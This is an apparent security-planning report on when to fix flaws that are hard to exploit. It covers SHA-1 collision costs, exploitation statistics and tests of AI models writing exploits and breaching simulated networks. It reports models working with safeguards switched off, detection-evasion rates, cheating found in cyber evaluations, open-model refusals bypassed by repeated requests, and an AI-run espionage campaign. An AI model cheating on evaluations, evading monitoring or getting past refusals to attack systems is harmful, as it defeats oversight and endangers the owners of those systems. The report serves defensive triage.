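The falling cost of computing is easier to forecast than a leak, and the SHA-1 hash function is an unusually good test case. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature covers the fingerprint rather than the file. If an attacker can produce two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. In 2005 researchers announced a way to find SHA-1 collisions with far less work than brute force, but it was still too expensive for anyone to carry out.

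The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a forecast in October 2012 by Jesse Walker of Intel. Walker started with an attack that needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations and calculated the cost as follows:

- At 2^14 processor cycles per operation, the attack takes 2^74 cycles.
- One server provides 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack takes 2^13, or 8,192, server-years.
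- At about $350 per server-year, and with some rounding, the cost is $2.77 million.
- Server capacity doubles every 18 months while rents stay the same, so the cost halves every 18 months.

Walker concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university research project could by 2021. The table compares this forecast with later estimates. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated.

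| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | – |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000–560,000 for the main phase |
| 2018 | $173,000 | – |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 | – |

The 2015 estimate came from researchers who had used graphics cards to break an inner component of SHA-1. In *SHA-1 Freestart Collision*, Schneier (2015) wrote that earlier estimates might have been too conservative. A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first full collision in February 2017. The range for that year reflects the difference between the cheapest cloud prices and list prices.

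In 2020, *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, by Leurent and Peyrin, estimated the cost of an ordinary collision at $11,000, about a sixth of the forecast. The two researchers also carried out a more dangerous attack, a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker can choose different opening content for each of the two files. They used it to make two encryption keys with different owners' names, so that a signature vouching for one also vouched for the other. They estimated the cost of this attack at $45,000 but paid $75,000, because rental prices were higher at the time and they lost some time tuning it. The computation took two months on 900 graphics cards. An attacker would have to pay for it only once, because the result could be reused against many victims.

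The forecast came close partly because its errors offset one another. One commenter on Schneier's site pointed out that a current Intel processor needed roughly 2^8 cycles per operation, not 2^14, which would cut the cost of the attack by a factor of about 60. Others objected that Amazon's prices fell much more slowly than Walker assumed, and that the server Amazon rented out at that price was about ten times less powerful than the one in Walker's calculation.

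Walker had also warned that the estimate left out graphics cards and improvements in the attack itself. Another commenter had warned in 2012 that a thousandfold improvement "could pop up tomorrow morning (or in a couple of years)". Improvements in the attack turned out to be especially important. Leurent and Peyrin cut the work for an ordinary collision from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations on the same graphics card, a factor of about 11. At their rental prices, a collision using the older method would have cost around $125,000, slightly more than the lowest estimate for 2017, so nearly all of the fall in cost after 2017 came from a better method rather than cheaper computing.

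A forecast that only extends a price trend is likely to miss such jumps. Walker's forecast was still good enough for its purpose. If the price halves every 18 months, a sixfold error in price shifts the predicted date by about four years, and replacing SHA-1 has taken far longer than that.

### Twenty-five years to replace SHA-1

NIST encouraged a rapid move to the stronger SHA-2 family in 2006, a year after the theoretical attack on SHA-1. It deprecated SHA-1 for new digital signatures in 2011, and now plans to end the remaining approved uses of SHA-1 for protecting data by 31 December 2030. The attack took 12 years to go from theory to a real collision. If NIST meets its date, replacing SHA-1 will have taken about 25 years.

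Leurent and Peyrin give three reasons for the delay. Migration was expensive, an ordinary collision was hard to use against a real protocol, and for more than a decade nobody had produced one. The last two are the usual arguments for putting off the fix for a flaw that takes rare skill to exploit. Both were correct in 2012 but no longer were by 2020.

Setting a deadline early helped Chrome drop SHA-1 certificates before the first collision. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, decided to phase out the certificates. A year later some members proposed issuing them for another year. The researchers behind the 2015 estimate argued strongly against this, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal. Chrome stopped accepting the certificates in January 2017, a few weeks before the collision.

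Other software moved more slowly. When Leurent and Peyrin published, about 17% of the SSH (remote-login) servers in one internet scan still signed connections with SHA-1, and so did 3% of the million most popular websites. Even a system that normally uses a better algorithm is exposed if it still accepts SHA-1, because an attacker who intercepts the connection may be able to force both sides to use it. The migration is complete only when developers remove SHA-1 as an option. GitHub (2026) scheduled its removal from HTTPS connections for 15 September 2026, more than nine years after the first collision.

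Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, still depends on SHA-1 to identify files and changes. It has supported the stronger SHA-256 since 2020, but projects keep copies of their code on many machines and cannot convert them all at once, so the old and new formats have to work together. Corbet (2025) reported in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* that one developer had done almost all of this work, finishing about 100 of an estimated 200 to 400 patches. DeployHQ (2026) reported that SHA-1 was still Git's default in September 2026, and that the main obstacle was the lack of SHA-256 support on hosting sites such as GitHub.

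Individual products can change much faster. On 1 October 2019, Leurent and Peyrin told the developers of GnuPG, an encryption program, about their collision. On 25 November, the developers released a version that rejected newer SHA-1 identity signatures. Git's developers added a library that detects files made with the known collision techniques, which reduces the risk while the migration continues. A stopgap like this is worth looking for when a fix will be slow, though one that recognises known techniques may miss a new one.

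### Attacks that stayed rare

Spectre, made public in January 2018, lets one program read another's data by exploiting the way processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next. It affected almost every modern processor. Within a month the testing institute AV-TEST had collected 139 related malware samples, but most appeared to be copies of the researchers' demonstration code. In 2021 Google published a demonstration that could read data in the Chrome browser at about a kilobyte per second, and working exploits from a commercial testing toolkit were found on a public malware-scanning site. No large criminal campaign using Spectre is known to have followed.

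Tools for Spectre existed, but the attack was still unattractive. An attacker has to get code running on the victim's machine and then adapt the attack to the processor and the program. A successful attack reads data slowly and does not give control of the machine. Somebody who can already run code there usually has easier ways to steal a password. Browser makers also responded quickly by making timers less precise and putting websites in separate processes, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that the fixes were unnecessary.

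Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips. If a program reads the same rows of memory often enough, electrical interference can change bits in neighbouring rows. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel caused such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, and in 2015 Google's Project Zero showed that an ordinary program could use them to take control of a computer. Researchers later defeated the protections in two newer generations of memory, but there is still very little evidence that criminals have used Rowhammer.

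This attack still took a lot of work to repeat because the weak bits differ from one module to the next. The attacker has to find usable ones on each victim's machine, and some machines may have none. Published code spares an attacker the research, but they still have to do this search. EternalBlue, in contrast, worked in much the same way on a very large number of computers.

BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop service of older versions of Windows, looked much more like EternalBlue. It needed no password and could spread from machine to machine on its own. Microsoft released a patch on 14 May 2019, and both Microsoft and the NSA warned users to install it. Two weeks later, a scan found nearly a million unpatched machines on the internet. A public Metasploit module followed on 6 September, 115 days after the patch. Attackers used BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency miners that autumn, but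 the feared worm never appeared.

The main obstacle was reliability. The exploit depended on how the target's memory was laid out, and a wrong guess crashed the machine. Researchers noticed the autumn campaign because their decoy computers kept crashing. A worm that crashes many of its targets spreads poorly and draws attention. Criminals who wanted to get in through remote desktop could instead guess weak passwords, which took less effort and also worked on newer versions of Windows. A well-funded agency had already made EternalBlue reliable, but BlueKeep's users would have had to do that work themselves.

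### The work-averse attacker

Allodi and colleagues offer an economic explanation for why attackers pass over so many flaws. Security standards often assume that an attacker will eventually exploit any available weakness. In their model, developing an exploit has a large fixed cost while keeping an old one working costs almost nothing, so an attacker builds a new one only when the old one stops paying. The attacker waits if:

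- C ÷ (r × N) > δ ÷ (λ + δ) × Δθ

C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the expected revenue per machine and N is the number of machines in the target population. Δθ is the additional share of those machines that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

Suppose there are a million machines worth $10 each, and a new exploit would reach another 20% of them. Owners patch 90% of machines within six months, which makes λ about 4.6 a year, and the attacker's discount rate is 10% a year. With these invented figures, the attacker waits if the exploit costs more than about $42,500. The flaw therefore goes unexploited if expert labour brings the cost to $100,000, but if a tool lowers it to $5,000, the exploit is worth building immediately.

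The formula also predicts that mass attackers will rarely exploit two flaws in the same version of a program. The second exploit reaches no new machines, so Δθ is zero and the exploit is not worth acquiring.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and asked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. Reuse of the same flaw was the most common pattern in every category of software. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that an exploit typically lasted two years before attackers replaced it.

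Attackers had used two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, which should almost never happen under the model. This apparent exception was the most informative result. When the researchers compared the published exploit code, they found that the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first, so it had taken almost no work to develop. Attackers had ignored additional flaws when exploits took much more work.

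The evidence is limited because the data date from 2013 or earlier and cover one company's customers, the results for server software were mixed, and the main regression explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The paper also acknowledges another possible explanation, that the few people who can write exploits lack the time to write more, but considers it less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Which explanation is right matters less for triage, because a tool that replaces expert labour would remove either obstacle.

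The model describes mass attackers, who want many victims and don't much care which ones. It does not cover groups that pursue a few valuable targets and have the resources to develop an exploit for a single victim. These groups account for a small share of attacks, but they are the most likely to want a leading AI developer's model weights.

### How often and how quickly attackers exploit flaws

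The security company VulnCheck (2026) reports that 1% of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 were confirmed to be exploited. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction V6* found evidence of exploitation for 473 of more than 18,000 flaws from 2019, or about 2.6%, and exploitation of only 6% of those reached more than one in 100 organisations. The share depends heavily on which flaws are counted. An older study of a few very popular products, including Windows and Internet Explorer, found that 15% were exploited, so a flaw in a widely used AI product may deserve a higher starting estimate of its chance of exploitation than the average for all software.

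More flaws have public exploit code than are exploited. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found that about 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Among flaws that ever got such code, the median time to publication was two days, but a small number of very late cases raised the mean to 91. If no code appears in the first week, the chance that it will appear falls, but the remaining flaws include the late cases that matter most when a fix is slow.

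VulnCheck tracked exploits for about 10,500 flaws in 2025, though much of the AI-generated code among them did not work, according to CIO Dive. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation that year, about one-twelfth as many. Each of VulnCheck's 50 most targeted flaws had at least 20 working public exploits, CyberScoop reports.

Attacks on newly published flaws are also starting sooner. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018–2019 and five days in 2023. Garrity found that attackers exploited 28.96% of the flaws in the 2025 group on or before the day they entered the CVE catalogue, up from 23.6% in 2024. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 to 10 that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

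These figures don't measure how quickly expert attacks become common, because an attack on the first day may come from a skilled group that found the flaw itself. The CVE date is also an imperfect starting point, since some flaws appear in public advisories earlier, according to Garrity in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Average times to attack can look too short for recent flaws, because slower attacks haven't happened yet. For a flaw published last month, the data can only include attacks that came within a month.

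### What the record leaves out

In a 2017 RAND Corporation study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. The exploits targeted zero-days, flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public or obsolete. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. After a usable flaw was found, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days. Outsiders independently discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile each year.

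Ordinary statistics miss this kind of use while it stays secret. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before the leak, during which the flaw would have counted as unexploited. The 1% figure is therefore a minimum. Nobody knows how much higher the true figure is, but the gap is probably widest for high-skill attacks, whose owners have the strongest reasons to use them sparingly. Spectre attacks are especially hard to count because they may leave no trace in ordinary logs.

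Famous cases create the opposite bias. People remember EternalBlue because it spread, and forget the thousands of flaws with public exploit code that attackers never used. A team that relies on well-known incidents will overestimate the chance that an exploit becomes a common tool. Successful defence also distorts the record, since browser changes may have prevented Spectre attacks and patching reduced the number of machines open to BlueKeep. A team that finds no reports of exploitation can be fairly confident that mass attackers are not using the flaw, but much less confident that no state or skilled private group is using it.

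## How much AI has lowered the skill needed to exploit a flaw

Somebody with rare skill used to have to write an exploit before it could be published, rented out or leaked. An AI model can now do some of that work on request, so an attack can become easy even if nobody has released or leaked a tool for it. The evidence from 2026 includes tests of models working alone, records of real misuse and measurements of how soon freely available models catch up. A study by Anthropic is the most useful for triage because it reports what exploits cost and includes flaws that Microsoft had already rated for likelihood of exploitation.

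### From patch to exploit

A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the software before and after the update and work out what was wrong. Only specialists could do this, and they worked slowly, which gave owners time to install the update. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could do this work. They compared Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, with weaker Claude models that were already on public sale. They switched off the weaker models' safeguards.

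The first experiment used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript code in web pages. The model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the software from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. To prove that it had found the flaw and could trigger it, the model first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the patched one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that ran its own code and read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach.

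The second experiment used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each let someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model worked from the compiled programs, an automated reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public advisory. The model again had to cause a crash and then gain full control.

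Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The researchers reran the Windows submissions on fresh machines and used another model to look for cheating. That precaution is necessary, since AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

| Task | Opus 4.8 (public) | Mythos Preview | First success by Mythos Preview | Last success by Mythos Preview |
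|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox crash | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 12 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Firefox exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 | just under 1 hour | about 12 hours |
| Windows crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 31 minutes | within 6 hours |
| Windows exploit | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 | – | – |

The 31-minute figure is the time to the first Windows crash, not to a working exploit. The Firefox times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

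The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage, or roughly $120 each. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, an average of about $2,000. That average is slightly misleading for a triage team, which usually worries about one particular flaw. If the $15,700 covers the attempts on all 21 flaws, an attacker would pay about $750 per flaw for a 38% chance of success.

The public models were much better at triggering crashes than at building exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 flaws, but neither produced a Windows exploit. In some attempts, Opus 4.8 built several of the necessary pieces but could not combine them. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Models that anyone could buy were therefore able to find and trigger patched flaws, at least with safeguards off, but finishing an exploit still depended heavily on having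 the best model.

Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers gave three models 50 attempts to crash Firefox using each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

Firefox and Windows both update quickly by industry standards, but more slowly than these attacks. The Firefox patches took a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code to users. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mozilla has since begun releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

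In the previous section's invented example of the work-averse attacker model, an exploit was worth building if it cost less than about $42,500, and a $2,000 exploit is far below that. An attack costs more than the exploit alone, though, because the attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for somebody who can already run code on the machine. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and a real attack would normally also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which limits what code from a web page can reach.

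Every task also started from a patch, so the study provides little evidence about flaws that nobody has fixed. Its findings apply less directly to hosted AI services, which a developer can repair centrally without giving attackers a patch to study. A developer that ships an agent scaffold to customers has to release its patches, and should assume that somebody can turn one into an exploit within hours.

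### What the results mean for difficulty ratings

In its Exploitability Index, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through at least one rated "unlikely".

The model crashed Windows with 18 flaws in total, so it succeeded on only five of the seven that Microsoft had rated as more likely to be exploited or as already exploited. The low-rated flaws were therefore no harder for it to trigger, though there were too few flaws to conclude that they were easier. Xiao and colleagues do not break down the eight full exploits by rating. If each exploit used a different one of these 18 flaws, at least three must have used low-rated flaws, because only five of the 18 were rated higher.

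These results undermine one reason for a low rating, that writing the exploit takes an expert. Xiao and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the ratings are "calibrated to human researchers". But the results don't show that Microsoft's ratings were wrong. The study measured what a model could do in a laboratory, while the index forecasts what attackers will do, and they may leave a flaw alone because they have an easier way in. A crash is also much less than the working exploit code that the index covers. A flaw that Microsoft rated low for another reason, such as depending on an unusual configuration, may still deserve its rating.

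More recent tests on different targets also suggest that people are poor at predicting which tasks will be hard for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security company's work with OpenAI. In the main test, the model was given 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

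| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard ones than of the medium ones. Only the elite challenges were clearly beyond both models. A defender judging which targets were safe from these models would have learned little from a "medium" or "hard" label, but could still have used "elite".

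Some of the successes used zero-days. GPT-6 Astra found one in a widely used open-source database and developed an exploit that let it run commands on the server. It found another in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so this exploit alone would not compromise an ordinary user. Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

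A developer can check some difficulty ratings directly. If a team is deferring a fix because the exploit takes rare expertise, it can ask the strongest model it has access to for an exploit, in an isolated test system. A working exploit shows that the rating is wrong, and getting one may take only a few attempts. Failure is weaker evidence that the rating is right, because a later model, or the same model with more compute, may succeed.

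### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit for one flaw rarely gives an attacker what they want, so AISI also tests whether models can plan and carry out a complete attack on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

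That network was weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way through. Its successor, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberate way through. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run the first time AISI used it.

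| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so this time is not comparable to the five months AISI spent building the range, although some press coverage compared them.

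How the models got in is more worrying than the price. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen this before in its ranges. Putting off a fix because an attack would need original research is therefore riskier than it was even in summer 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls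 the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than this test required.

The lack of defenders matters most, because models have improved little at evasion. In a set of smaller tasks, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success in exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. A team that has to leave a difficult flaw open can therefore still benefit a good deal from monitoring it, at least until models get better at evasion.

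AISI's hardened network and Irregular's hardened targets produced different results, but the tasks also differed. Irregular's challenges often required breaking into a particular product, whereas a model in Zero Energy could look for any combination of weaknesses that led to the goal. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, described in its *path to astra*, covers both kinds of task. A model qualifies if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results to support the "Critical" rating, particularly on the second condition.

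Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

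### What a novice gains

Uplift is what an AI model lets an attacker do beyond what the attacker's other tools allow. For a high-skill attack, a triage team would most like to know the uplift to novices. None of the tests above measures it directly, because the models worked alone and researchers had prepared everything the models needed.

The best-known evidence about novices is an anecdote. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find flaws that would let them run code on a remote system. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This shows that a person can get an exploit without knowing how to write one. But these engineers are skilled programmers who use Anthropic's models every day, and Anthropic did not compare them with a group working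 without the model.

A controlled trial would randomly assign novices to work with or without a model on the same flaws, none of which has a published exploit. Both groups would need internet access and ordinary hacking tools, since otherwise the measured benefit would include help that attackers can already get elsewhere. The trial would also need a group of experts, to show how much of the gap between novices and experts the model closes. No adequate trial appears to be public for exploit development, so claims about how much a typical novice gains rest on inference.

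If a model can complete an exploit alone in a test, a novice needs only enough skill to set up the task, pay for it and recognise a success. Those requirements may still exclude many people. In the N-day study, somebody had to prepare a test machine, obtain the two versions of the program and run the tools that reconstruct its code. But the skills for this preparation are much more common than those for kernel exploitation, and one person can package the preparation for others. If a model fails when working alone, a novice probably can't rescue the attempt, although an expert might. The tests are therefore better evidence about novices than about experts, who could gain a lot from AI even on tasks that the models can't finish alone.

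### What attackers have done with AI

Records of misuse show what people do with models when safeguards are on and the targets are real. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, chosen because there was enough detail to classify what the users did. All used generally available models, so the study doesn't cover misuse of Mythos Preview.

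Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the 832 users developed malware, and 84% sought help avoiding or disabling defences. Only 54 (6.5%) used a model for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The techniques people asked about changed little over the year, with a small shift from building malware towards working inside networks they had already entered.

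Anthropic gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm could result. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded.

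A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. In the second half of the year, more people of low or moderate skill were using models during live attacks and not just to prepare for them. These findings fit the idea that models partly replace expertise, but they don't measure how much models helped. Nobody knows what these people could have done without a model, and Anthropic may have missed the skilled users who were best at hiding.

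A capable group used Claude, a public model, to get into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. The spying campaign, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, received the maximum risk score. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model run large parts of the attack by itself. Such software can spread in the same way as the exploit kits described in the previous section.

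AI-assisted attacks now appear to be spreading. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

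The NCSC added that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses. So far, the increase seems to come from doing familiar attacks faster and at lower cost. This is expected under the work-averse attacker model as long as familiar attacks stay profitable, and it is a reason not to move every difficult flaw to the top of the queue. This pattern is weaker evidence about the next year or two, because the most capable models have been available only with safeguards or to selected users.

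Defenders have the same kinds of tools and some advantages, such as access to their own source code and, for approved security users, to models with fewer restrictions. However, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A failed exploit usually does an attacker little harm, while a bad patch can stop a working system. AI is therefore likely to speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more than testing and installing those fixes, which often makes up much of the lead time.

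### How long the ability stays under developers' control

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and restrict their strongest models to people they have vetted. People can avoid these controls once an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, becomes equally capable. They can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The strongest one AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks covering individual skills, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated network attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it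 used only a few simulated networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The safeguards on these models were easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got it to comply. The open models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

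The table adds these delays to the month when each of three closed models appeared or when AISI published tests of it. The ten-month delay is a cautious upper figure from the 2025 measurements.

| Closed model | Known by | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
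| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

These dates are rough planning assumptions. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two of the three dates for Mythos Preview have passed, but AISI's list of publications through late October 2026 contains no report of an open model at that level and no newer estimate of the delay. It does include a joint evaluation with AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, which found that the open model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US models in July.

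The delay could also be longer for complete attacks than for single exploits, as it was for GLM-5.2. But some attackers will not have to wait for an open model, because they can buy resold access to a closed one or find a jailbreak. If Mythos Preview can already write an exploit for a flaw, a developer should therefore not count on more than a few months before people outside any company's control can write one too. A fix that starts in December 2026 and takes a year would be finished after every date in the table.

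## Weighing an attack that may become cheap before the fix is ready

If attackers may gain an ability before a fix is finished, the fix's priority should depend on the attack rate expected around its finish date, not today's rate. Starting three months later usually means finishing three months later, and attacks may be much more common during those added months of exposure. The flaw would stay open until the original finish date either way.

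### The lead-time rule

The rule needs four estimates:

- **L:** the loss from one successful attack
- **r:** the number of successful attacks expected per year at today's rate
- **h:** the number of years in which the cost of the attack halves
- **T:** the lead time of the fix, in years

Assume that the attack rate doubles each time the cost halves. By the time the fix is finished, the rate will be r × 2^(T/h), and a quarter's delay adds roughly this loss:

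- Cost of delay ≈ L × r × 2^(T/h) × 0.25

The exact figure is somewhat higher because the rate keeps rising during the extra quarter:

- Cost of delay = L × r × 2^(T/h) × (h ÷ ln 2) × (2^(0.25/h) − 1)

This means scoring the attack as it will be on the day the fix would be finished. The table applies the exact formula to three flaws that take equal effort to fix. All the inputs are invented, and losses are in millions of dollars.

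| | Rare attack, two-week fix | Rare attack, 18-month fix | Common attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per attack (L) | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Attacks per year today (r) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Cost halves every (h) | 6 months | 6 months | steady rate |
| Cost of a quarter's delay at today's rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a quarter's delay by the lead-time rule | 0.32 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

A ranking by today's attack rate puts the common attack first and ties the two rare ones. The lead-time rule puts the 18-month fix first, because the attack will be eight times as frequent when the work ends. It puts the two-week fix last because, although the attack it prevents is just as damaging and is getting easier just as fast, the team can start later and still finish early. If the team keeps putting that fix off, after about four months further delay will do more harm than delaying the fix for the common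 flaw.

Suppose the team can start only one of these fixes each quarter. If it follows the lead-time rule, the delays to the other two cost $1.3 million in total. If it starts with the common flaw, the delays cost $3.2 million or $6.1 million, depending on which of the two tied flaws it takes up next.

You can check such a ranking by hand by counting how many times a rare attack's rate must double before the fix is finished. At today's rate, each rare attack costs half as much per quarter as the common one, so its rate has to double about once. For the 18-month fix, that means doubling every 19 months or less, approximately. A flaw that starts out a quarter as costly would need two doublings, and one an eighth as costly would need three.

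Fixes rarely take equal effort. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) ranks repairs by how much they reduce the expected rate of exploitation per unit of effort, and the scores here can be divided by effort in the same way. If the 18-month fix took four times as much work as the others, its score would fall from 2.4 to 0.6, only just ahead of the common flaw. A long lead time doesn't always mean a lot of work, since much of an 18-month project may be spent waiting for equipment.

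Even if the team starts the 18-month fix today, it can expect to lose $5 million to attacks before it finishes. A stopgap that blocked half of those attacks would save about $2.5 million, slightly more than starting the full fix a quarter earlier would save.

### How this differs from earlier work on patch timing

System administrators have long faced a related decision, which is when to install a patch that already exists. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing it at the earliest time when:

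- chance that the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

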